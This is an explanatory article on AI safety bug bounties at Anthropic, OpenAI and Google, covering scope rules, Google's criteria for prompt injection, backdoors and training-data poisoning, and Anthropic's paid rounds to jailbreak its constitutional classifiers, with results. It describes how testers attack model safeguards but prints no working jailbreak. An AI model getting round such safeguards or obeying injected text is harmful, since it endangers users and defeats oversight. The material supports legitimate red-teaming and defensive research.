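# Bug bounties for AI model safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

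## Bug bounties for AI before August 2024

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report flaws in its systems. Software companies have run bug bounties for years, and since 2023 several AI developers have extended them to their models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Much of what they pay for is conventional software flaws, such as a way to read another customer's data. The harder case is getting a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. When Anthropic announced a bounty for findings of this kind in August 2024, OpenAI and Google were already paying for flaws in their AI products, but their rules excluded such findings.

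### How a software bounty works

Bug bounties grew out of bad relations between software vendors and the independent researchers who probed their products. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes an arrangement in which researchers are paid for their findings and companies get time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Many companies have a hosting platform run their program day to day. HackerOne hosts Anthropic's program and Bugcrowd hosts OpenAI's, while Google runs its own, which it calls a vulnerability reward program (VRP).

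The company first sets the scope, which lists the systems that outsiders may test and the methods they may not use. For example, a company can exclude certain web domains or forbid tests that interrupt its business (HackerOne, *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?*). Some companies add a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found a safe harbor in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that do not.

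A tester who finds a possible flaw sends a private report. The report has to identify the affected system and the type of bug, according to Bugcrowd's *Reporting a Bug*, and it should let somebody else repeat the attack. The platform's staff then triage the report by checking that the finding is in scope and is a real vulnerability, looking for earlier reports of it, and trying to reproduce it, as Bugcrowd's *Managed Triage Guide* (2023) explains. The check for duplicates matters to testers because programs usually pay only the first person to report a flaw.

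Bug bounty programs pay according to the severity of the flaw. Bugcrowd uses five levels, from P1 for the most urgent flaws down to P5, and takes its starting level from a public list of common bugs. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, uses an industry formula called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. An engineer records how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do anything. The engineer also rates the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formula turns those answers into a score from 0 to 10, which guides the bounty.

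Under its *HackerOne Process*, GitLab pays part of the larger bounties at triage and may pay the rest after 30 days, even if its engineers have not yet confirmed a fix. It publishes the details 90 days after releasing the patch. The July 2026 version of HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* allows a company to let resolved reports become public within 30 days unless someone objects, require its approval for each disclosure, or forbid disclosure altogether. Private programs, which admit only people the company has invited or accepted, require non-disclosure by default, and HackerOne advises anyone who intends to publish not to join them.

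### Why jailbreaks fit badly

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, writes text in response to a prompt. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, and some add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets it to produce content these safeguards should have blocked.

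In third-party prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the text makes the agent act against its user, for instance by sending private messages to a stranger. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim, and an engineer can inspect the user's account and data for damage. This makes prompt injection much more similar to the flaws that bounties already covered.

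Jailbreaks are hard to handle at nearly every step from triage onward. An engineer who confirms an ordinary bug can usually find the faulty code, change it and test again. A model's refusals come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers at once, so there is often no single line to correct. The developer can retrain the model or tighten a classifier, which makes a whole family of attacks less likely to work but doesn't prove that none will. Brown and Jaycox (2024), a security engineer and a policy counsel at Google, wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that the possible jailbreaks for a given model may be infinite in number. This also makes duplicates hard to identify. Two prompts with different wording might exploit the same weakness, and a program that pays only the first reporter needs a rule for deciding whether they do.

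Reports are also hard to reproduce reliably, because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and closely related models respond differently. Brown and Jaycox describe Google staff who cannot reproduce a report and do not know whether they made a mistake, the reporter did, or the behavior appears only once in a hundred tries.

Severity may be the most awkward concept to apply. The scoring formula measures damage to a system, but a jailbreak typically leaves the system's data and availability untouched. Its severity depends on whether the resulting text is accurate, whether a search engine would have supplied it anyway, and what a malicious reader could do with it. Security engineers have no standard scale for judging these factors.

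These difficulties are real, but Google already paid for flaws without a clean fix. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover "abuse risks", which are ways of misusing a feature that Google wants to keep. One example in the rules is a technique for flooding a Google Maps listing with fake reviews that Google's defenses miss. Google responds to such abuse by adding protections that make it harder at scale, which is roughly what a developer does about jailbreaks. The case against paying for jailbreaks therefore cannot rest only on the lack of a patch, and has to depend more on the problems of duplicates and severity.

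Most companies nevertheless excluded jailbreaks from their bug bounties. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, running to August 2025, 11 vendors mentioned jailbreaks and only 3 accepted them. In explaining why they excluded AI flaws in general, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behavior as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not patch the problem.

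### The 2020 proposal and Twitter's experiment

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), published before ChatGPT's release, recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", which would pay outsiders to report harmful model behavior. The paper argued that outsiders had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Journalists and civil society groups had exposed many of the known cases, and users tended to complain about problems on social media. A company that offered money and a reporting channel might hear about problems before they became public.

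Brundage and colleagues did not think software bug bounties could be applied to AI unchanged. They listed what a developer would have to work out, including how much to pay for findings of different severity, how to judge submissions, how to ensure timely disclosure and how to avoid perverse incentives. They also warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance about any system. They took a more relaxed view of repairs than OpenAI and Google later would, saying a developer might reasonably pay for a finding it could not yet fix, since accurate documentation of a system's limits is useful to the people who rely on it.

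Twitter tried the bias part of the proposal a year later. Its picture-cropping software used a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in an image. Users had complained in 2020 that the software treated some groups unfairly. Twitter (2021) released the code and invited anyone with a HackerOne account to look for harms between July 30 and August 6, 2021. It kept the contest separate from its security bounty program and told participants not to send bias reports to that program.

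The winning entry in Twitter's first algorithmic bias bounty challenge showed that the model favored slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group photographs, and the third-placed entry found that it preferred English to Arabic script in memes. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the grading rubric as the organizers' hardest task. The rubric had to be concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to admit harms that nobody at Twitter had foreseen. The organizers assigned different numbers of points to different types of harm and graded the written argument along with the code. This was a workable substitute for a severity score, but it relied on a panel of judges and a closing date, which a standing bounty doesn't have.

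The stakes of Twitter's contest were small, with $7,000 paid out in total (Tech Brew, 2021). AlgorithmWatch objected in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the company had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm while keeping its timeline-ranking algorithm closed. Twitter had also begun to phase out automatic cropping in May, before the contest started, so it never had to show that it could fix the problems entrants found. Other organizations later ran similar contests, including one on language models by the US Department of Defense (*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, 2025).

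### OpenAI's bounty of April 2023

OpenAI opened its bug bounty program on April 11, 2023, just over four months after the release of ChatGPT. It offered from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries" (OpenAI, 2023), and the usual reward for a single flaw was $200 to $6,500. Bugcrowd handled submissions and payments. Testers could look for faults in logins, permissions, payments, plug-ins and the interface that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

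OpenAI's bug bounty program did not pay people for getting a model to misbehave. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reported on launch day that the content of prompts and responses was out of scope unless it had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. OpenAI's reason was that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often call for substantial research. A July 2024 copy of the program page lists the exclusions under a heading that tells readers to stop and not skim. They include jailbreaks, getting the model to explain how to do "bad things", getting it to write malicious code, and hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact.

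OpenAI invited people to report these problems, including jailbreaks, through a separate feedback form, but it did not pay for the reports. By July 2024, it had extended its safe harbor, which offers researchers legal protection, to research on model behavior. It also reserved the right to reward academic work on model safety "in some very limited cases".

Within a day of the launch of OpenAI's program, Bugcrowd's page showed 14 accepted reports of ordinary security vulnerabilities and an average payout of $1,287.50, according to Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but one payment of $6,500 raised the average. By March 2026 the program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

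Early criticism focused more on secrecy than on scope. OpenAI required testers to keep their findings confidential until it authorized their release. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told TechTarget that the requirement was "shortsighted" and that the best researchers refuse to give up the right to publish in exchange for pay that isn't guaranteed.

### The White House commitment

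On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Under the fourth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include its AI systems in an existing bug bounty.

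The wording let a company keep the promise by extending an existing bounty, without paying for any jailbreaks. The commitment also applied only to models more powerful overall than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the agreements did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all accepted the same text a year before Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, so this shared promise may be one source of any later resemblance between their programs.

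### Google's criteria of October 2023

Google acted on the promise within about three months. On October 26, 2023, *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced a bounty for generative AI. Google (2023) published the criteria the same day and cited the White House commitments as the reason. Google added the AI rules to its existing reward program and did not launch a dedicated AI program until October 2025.

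The criteria sort attack scenarios into those that qualify for a reward and those that do not.

| Category | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Prompt injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account or assets | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other false or forbidden content in the user's own session |
| | Prompt injection into a tool whose response feeds decisions that directly affect victims | |
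| | Extraction of a model's hidden starting instructions, if they contain sensitive information | |
| Training data extraction | Word-for-word recovery of sensitive, non-public training data | Recovery of public or harmless training data |
| Manipulating models | A hidden trigger ("backdoor") that reliably sets off chosen behavior in a Google model, if the output changes a victim's account or data | |
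| | Tampering with training data to steer output in a victim's session, under the same condition | |
| Adversarial perturbation (inputs that produce a repeatable but very unexpected output) | Reliable misclassification in a security control that an attacker can exploit | Wrong outputs with no plausible route to harm |
| Model theft | Extraction of the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact extraction, or extraction from a model that is not confidential |
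| Anything else | Any other bug that meets the ordinary test for a security or abuse issue | Harmful uses already possible with other tools |
| | | Issues Google already knows about |
| | | Possible copyright infringement |

Most of the scenarios Google paid for have an identifiable victim. The attacker alters someone's account, reads someone's secrets or bypasses a control that protects other people. In model theft, the victim is Google. Jailbreaks lack such a victim because, as Brown and Jaycox put it, they typically affect only the user's own session. Google sent complaints about content to a separate channel, much as OpenAI did. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 12 reporting systems, reports that such divisions confuse the people who find flaws. It cites Google's prompt attacks, of which three types qualify and the fourth belongs elsewhere, as an example of a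 clearly stated scope whose limits a reporter must still work out.

Google also declined to pay for a model's answer to a harmful question when the answer was already available online. That rule alone could have allowed a reward for a jailbreak that extracted dangerous, hard-to-find information, but the own-session rule excluded it.

In the March 2025 version of its pay scale, Google based rewards for abuse-related flaws, including those in AI products, on the impact and probability of an attack. An attack that scored high on both earned up to $13,337, and one that scored low on both earned only a public credit. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, as well as the number of users at risk. Probability depended partly on whether the attacker needed prior access and how likely the victim was to notice. Both criteria are hard to apply to a person who jailbreaks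 a chatbot alone at home.

Google was paying researchers to find flaws in its AI well before August 2024. In 2023 it invited researchers to a live-hacking event, a short gathering to attack chosen products, in this case its language models. Google (2024) reported in March that the event had led to 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards, roughly $2,500 a report. One finding was a prompt injection against Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, that led to data theft. The rewards were less than 1% of the $10 million Google paid in all bounties in 2023 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Paid $10m in Bug Bounties to Security Researchers in 2023*).

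The standing offer produced less. By December 2024 it had drawn more than 140 reports and paid out just over $50,000, an average of about $360 per report, including those that earned nothing. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, which Brown and Jaycox said was close to the rate across Google's wider program. Google (2025) later gave slightly higher totals, 150 reports and $55,000, and listed the live event separately.

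Researchers told Google throughout the year that they wanted a wider scope, especially one that included jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox did not promise to include them, but planned to give grants to selected researchers who would study jailbreaks and help Google work out how to rate their impact and recognize duplicates. They announced this plan in December 2024, four months after Anthropic first offered to pay for jailbreaks.

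## August 2024 to February 2025: Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks

On August 8, 2024, Anthropic announced that it would pay outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. It ran the program privately over two months, then opened a similar challenge to the public for a week in February 2025. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the private round, but one team found one in the public challenge.

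### The announcement

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes a smaller, invitation-only bounty that already paid researchers for safety problems in the company's released models. In the new program, selected testers would get early access to an unreleased safeguard and try to get past it in a controlled setting. Applications closed on August 16, and Anthropic planned to contact successful applicants in the fall.

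Anthropic wanted novel jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions, and one that produced only a single harmful answer would earn nothing.

The fixed question set made severity much easier to judge, because Anthropic chose the questions in advance and could count how many the model answered. The number of possible jailbreaks, which might be infinite, also mattered less, because Anthropic was testing whether the safeguard as a whole was good enough and was not promising to fix each jailbreak. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for dangerous capabilities, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons needs stronger safeguards before release.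 Anthropic hoped this system would meet that requirement.

### Whether Anthropic was first

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* introduced the program by claiming that "No tech company currently has a formalized process" for paying independent researchers who find safety flaws in its chatbot's outputs. Taken literally, this was wrong, because Anthropic's earlier bounty was such a process. The same article calls the new program an expansion of an existing one.

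Other companies had already run similar programs. Microsoft opened a bounty for its Bing chatbot in October 2023, with rewards of $2,000 to $15,000. According to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*, eligible findings included ways around the chatbot's restrictions on behavior or session length, which seems to cover at least some jailbreaks. By December 2024, however, Microsoft said it typically paid nothing for offensive replies or for prompt attacks whose results only the attacker sees. Even earlier, in December 2022, OpenAI's month-long *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* offered entrants a chance to win $500 in credits for reporting problematic outputs.

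In June 2024, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, launched 0Din, a bounty for flaws in large language models, according to CyberMaterial's *Mozilla Launches 0Din Bug Bounty* (2024). Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* compares 0Din to older programs that buy flaws in almost any vendor's software. The launch statement named prompt injection and tampering with training data, and by August Mozilla's *0Din* (2024) also listed jailbreaks as eligible for rewards. This doesn't strictly contradict Axios, since Mozilla was paying for flaws in other companies' chatbots.

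Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, was more careful in the same Axios article, saying that developers' bounties had not focused on jailbreaks and that many excluded them. That fits the OpenAI and Google rules of the time. Anthropic appears to have been the first major developer to advertise a bounty specifically for jailbreaks of its own models, and such bounties were still unusual a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares seven developers and lists Anthropic's rewards for universal jailbreaks beside a Google program that excludes jailbreaks and a Meta program restricted to privacy and security.

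### How the private round worked

The safeguard consisted of two classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. One checked the user's prompts and the other checked the model's replies. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The classifier for replies scored the text while the model was still writing and could stop the reply partway.

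Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including six recruited by other routes. It had an earlier Claude model grade the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted those with the highest scores. Most of them had jailbroken models before. Of those invited, 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system was built.

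The testers all worked on the same ten questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic's announcement had also mentioned cybersecurity, but this round did not cover it. To decide whether an answer was detailed enough to count, Anthropic first put each question to a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse, and made a rubric of the key details in those unrestricted answers. A language model then counted how many of the details appeared in each answer a tester obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the unrestricted answers. For example, if unrestricted answers averaged 10 points out of 12, a tester needed at least 5.

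The reward for a report rose with the number of questions passed. For most of the program, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and resubmit once. They also had to give the ID number of each message. If a report passed on at least two questions, staff used those numbers to retrieve the exchanges from Anthropic's records and grade them again. Staff therefore didn't have to reproduce the results themselves, which Brown and Jaycox had described as a problem at Google.

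Sharma and colleagues estimated the testers' effort from usage logs. They divided the program into short blocks of time and counted a tester as working in any block that contained a query. They surveyed 69 testers about their hours and chose the block length that best matched the replies. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is therefore cautious, though people may overstate their hours in surveys.

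### Results of the private round

The testers submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28, mostly because they were not applicable or dealt with the wrong subject. None of the remaining 85 passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unrestricted answer, no report passed more than five. The most successful tester reached six by combining several reports.

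The questions varied a lot in difficulty. Only four reports passed the hardest one, while more than 30 passed the easiest, so a different set of ten questions could have changed the result considerably.

One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The investigators traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, which let a short stretch of text through after the system had flagged it. They did not count this against the classifiers. That is reasonable for judging the method, but a real user would still have received the text.

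The grading was also imperfect because it rewarded matching details, so long, general answers could score well without giving usable instructions. In one case, a tester's answer scored 8 points out of 12, only two points below an unrestricted answer, but the researchers found the tester's answer less useful when they read it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the rubric rather than the safeguard. They acknowledge that the rubric could also score useful answers too low.

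Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, almost all of it for partial successes. It also collected real attacks that it could use to test each part of its system. On a random sample of the testers' prompts, a model with ordinary refusal training gave a sufficiently detailed answer about 14% of the time. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple calculation to explain why partial success is less dangerous than it might look. They imagined a weapons process with 50 steps, all of which have to work. They assumed that a novice with an unrestricted model completes each step 95% of the time, so the whole process succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. For the guarded model, they assumed that the attacker gets a full answer on 60% of the steps and a half-detailed answer on the other 40%, where the chance of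 success drops to 50%. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.77^50, or about two in a million.

They present this as an illustration, not an estimate, which seems right. The huge reduction comes from assuming the steps are independent and one failure ends the attempt. A real person could ask a follow-up question and try the step again.

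### The cost in refusals and computing

The system that withstood the private round was impractical to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and was expensive to run. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the computing cost.

These two results come from different systems. The bounty's testers never attacked the improved version, which guarded only against chemical weapons. It was evaluated with automated tests instead, where it blocked more than 95% of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider range of material from the bounty, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The version for chemical weapons also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in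 a very difficult science test, so chemists would have noticed it more than most users.

Anthropic later narrowed this gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor that refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to give fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

### The public demonstration

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and invited anyone to attack it until February 10. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader judged the answers. It had no prize until February 5, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak.

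According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Valen Tagliabue finished first. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won the prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged a third winner's method borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the other two winners, including Tagliabue, as using several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000, made up of the $30,000 it had promised and $25,000 it later decided to give the two finishers who had not won a prize.

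In all, 13,960 users tried the demonstration and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The usual figures of 339 participants and about 3,700 hours cover only those who passed at least one question, because Anthropic wanted to measure the system against people with some skill at jailbreaking. The 3,700 hours may be a rough number. The Decoder quotes a post by Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that already gave this figure on February 9, a day before the challenge closed.

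Grading errors probably did not affect who won. The grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on the fourth question, but most users ran it again. Anthropic found that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. It also regraded the work of the two people who had stopped at the last level.

### Why the public result was different

| | Private round | Public demonstration |
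|---|---|---|
| Entry | By application and invitation | Open to anyone |
| People | 183 active testers | 13,960 users, of whom 339 passed a question |
| Length | About two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | About 3,700 for the 339; over 10,000 for all users |
| Questions | Ten on CBRN weapons | Eight on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Results after submission, usually with one retry | Automated grading throughout |
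| Rewards | Up to $15,000 a report, rising with each question passed | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to finish |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Open entry probably helped mainly by bringing in more people. Very few had the necessary skill: about 2.4% of users passed even one question, and only four entrants finished. A company that selects 405 people from written applications can easily miss someone with such rare skill. The disadvantage of open entry is that many people find nothing important. In The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, a Bugcrowd representative described less-skilled hackers in OpenAI's open bounty who were keen to learn but were not yet finding critical issues. Such people cost little in prize money, but in an ordinary bounty somebody has to read their reports. Anthropic avoided much of that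 work by using an automated grader.

But Anthropic also changed several other things at the same time. The public challenge had fewer questions, all on one subject, so a technique did not have to work as widely to count as universal. Participants could also use the grader to improve an attack repeatedly. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to test an answer by following its instructions. The classifiers may also have been less strict than the prototype, because Anthropic had reduced unnecessary refusals in the meantime.

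The prizes also gave people different reasons to continue. A tester in the private round who succeeded on six questions had already earned money and might have stopped there, whereas Anthropic had promised nothing for passing seven of the eight levels in the public challenge. Because so much changed between the two, comparing their results cannot show how much of the difference came from open entry.

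### What the testers earned per hour

The public challenge paid an average of about $15 per hour of participants' work ($55,000 for 3,700 hours). The private round paid about $20 ($95,000 for 4,720 hours), though its hours are uncertain and the plausible range is roughly $13 to $29.

The $15 an hour is an average across all 339 participants. The four winning entries received an average of $13,750 each, and the other 335 participants received nothing. If the hours of all 13,960 users are included, the average falls to $5.50 an hour or less. Anthropic added $25,000 after the challenge had ended, so participants knew in advance of only $30,000 in prizes, which works out at about $8 an hour. Some had started before any prize was offered.

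These are low rates for skilled security work, but they do not show what it would cost to hire people to do the same job. Many participants may have joined out of curiosity or for the reputation, and a company can't assume they would return every month at those rates. The totals also exclude what Anthropic spent on its own staff, HackerOne and running the models.

### What no success in 3,000 hours shows

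Testing that finds no universal jailbreak still puts a limit on how easy one is to find. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−rT). Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of almost exactly 3/T, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

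With 3,000 hours and no successes, the bound is 3/3,000, or one success per 1,000 hours. The private round therefore does not rule out a universal jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours of work on average. One person could do that much work in about six months full time, and a small group could do it much faster. With the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound falls to about one success per 1,600 hours.

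The difference between the two rounds' outcomes could easily have been luck. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the true rate had been the same in the private round, the same formula gives a chance of e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%, of finding none in 3,000 hours.

Both calculations treat every hour as equally likely to produce a success, which is a weak assumption because testers differ enormously in skill. If one serious participant in 339 could find a universal jailbreak and the others never would, however long they tried, a random group of 183 would have about a 58% chance of containing nobody who could do it. Thousands of extra hours from the same group would lower the calculated bound without making a success any more likely. Anthropic selected its private testers for skill rather than at random, but the number of testers still matters as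 well as their hours.

The rate also changes over time, because people learn from their failed attempts. In the public challenge, all four successes came in the last two days, which an average over the whole week doesn't show. If the challenge had ended after five days, nobody would have passed every level.

Rewards affect the result too. The private testers earned money as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced one. Some capable people may have decided that at most $15,000 was not worth months of effort, and others may have stayed away because private programs usually require non-disclosure. The bound applies to the people who took part on those terms, and is much weaker evidence about an attacker who wants the weapon and does not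 care about the prize. Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for its next private round, in May 2025.

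## From May 2025: private biology bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's May 2025 round was the first of several private bounties that gradually narrowed from CBRN weapons in general to biology. OpenAI, which had excluded jailbreaks from its 2023 bounty, began paying for universal jailbreaks in biology and chemistry two months later. By July 2026 both companies had standing programs with rolling applications, and the top reward was $35,000 at Anthropic and $50,000 at OpenAI. Anthropic has published detailed results from its tests, but OpenAI gives none in its announcements or in the system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) discussed below.

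### Anthropic's round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic (2025) asked testers to attack an updated version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it used them in any public product. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. Participants from the 2024 round started first, newcomers could apply for an invitation, and the round ended on May 18. Anthropic kept the round private to limit the number of participants so that its staff could respond to submissions quickly.

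The round was part of Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3, the stronger safeguards that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Anthropic believed some future models might need these safeguards and had been stress-testing them for several months. Testing them on an older model let outsiders look for weaknesses before a more dangerous model depended on the same protection.

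On May 22, four days after the round closed, Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4, and moved the participants to a new invitation-only bounty on it. The new bounty also covered other safety systems that Anthropic might develop. At the same time, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums, provided the jailbreaks produced information about biological threats.

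### Anthropic's standing program

The bounty has since become permanent. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak of its deployed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic reviews applications on a rolling basis. Anyone it accepts can submit a report through HackerOne at any time after signing a non-disclosure agreement.

Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and a model alias, a special model name that gives them free access to Anthropic's latest and most advanced model. The model has the same classifiers that protect it in public use. The bounty's scope changes whenever Anthropic replaces its top model, without a new announcement. Anthropic also runs occasional targeted rounds for classifiers it has not yet launched, as it did in May 2025.

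Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, which it grades with an internal rubric at its sole discretion. A tester therefore knows the maximum payment but cannot predict what a particular jailbreak will earn.

Anthropic also uses the program to check whether its monitoring systems detect the testers, which it can do because it knows who they are. It wants the program to be a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already circulating in public, too.

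### What Anthropic's testers found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four successive safeguards, each tested by outsiders working for bounties. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. As in 2024, an answer passed if it earned at least half of an unguarded model's score. The researchers called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it passed on more than five questions.

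| Safeguard | Model it protected | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | Reported as passing all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
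| The production system, whose first check reads the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The paper does not date its tests, but the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably come from the May 2025 round, since the model and the type of safeguard match. Four attacks passed all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. In the 2024 private round, nobody had passed all ten questions in what Anthropic estimated as more than 3,000 hours. Anthropic's private bounty had therefore produced universal jailbreaks, but the paper's abstract covers only the much stronger final system.

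The 27-hour average includes only testers who succeeded and leaves out those who worked as long or longer and found nothing, so it isn't an estimate of how long a typical tester would need. Still, some people broke the safeguard in less than a working week.

Anthropic responded by replacing its separate prompt and reply classifiers with one that processed both together. The old reply classifier did not have access to the prompt, so it sometimes misjudged text whose meaning depended on the question. Testers found only one attack on the new classifier that passed all eight questions, and the person who found it reported 100 hours of work. The new classifier needed about 50% more computing than the old pair, but after later changes the production system needs only 3.5% of what the old pair did. All four systems refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, so the improvement did not come from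 refusing many more legitimate requests.

The production system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities in the table, but that rate depends on a single attack. If the production system had been no better than the safeguard on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 such attacks on average. If attacks occur randomly at a constant rate, the chance of seeing one or none would then be e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%, so an improvement is likely but not certain. The same calculation using the two-stage system's rate gives about 48%, so the bounty results are almost no evidence of which of the two newest systems is stronger.

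The queries are not really comparable either. Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests, and returning testers had learned from earlier attempts. Cunningham and colleagues also report an estimated 1,736 hours of work against the production system. Testers found no universal jailbreak in that time, which by the rule of three limits the rate to about one per 580 hours. This bound is weaker than the 2024 private round's one per 1,000 hours only because the testers spent less time.

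Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak of the production system also depends on the definition. Anthropic's headline result is that no attack passed all eight questions, but the same paper defines a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that works on a majority of the questions. The one high-risk vulnerability passed at least six of the eight, so it would count as universal under that definition. Comparing safeguards between companies would require knowing which definition each company used.

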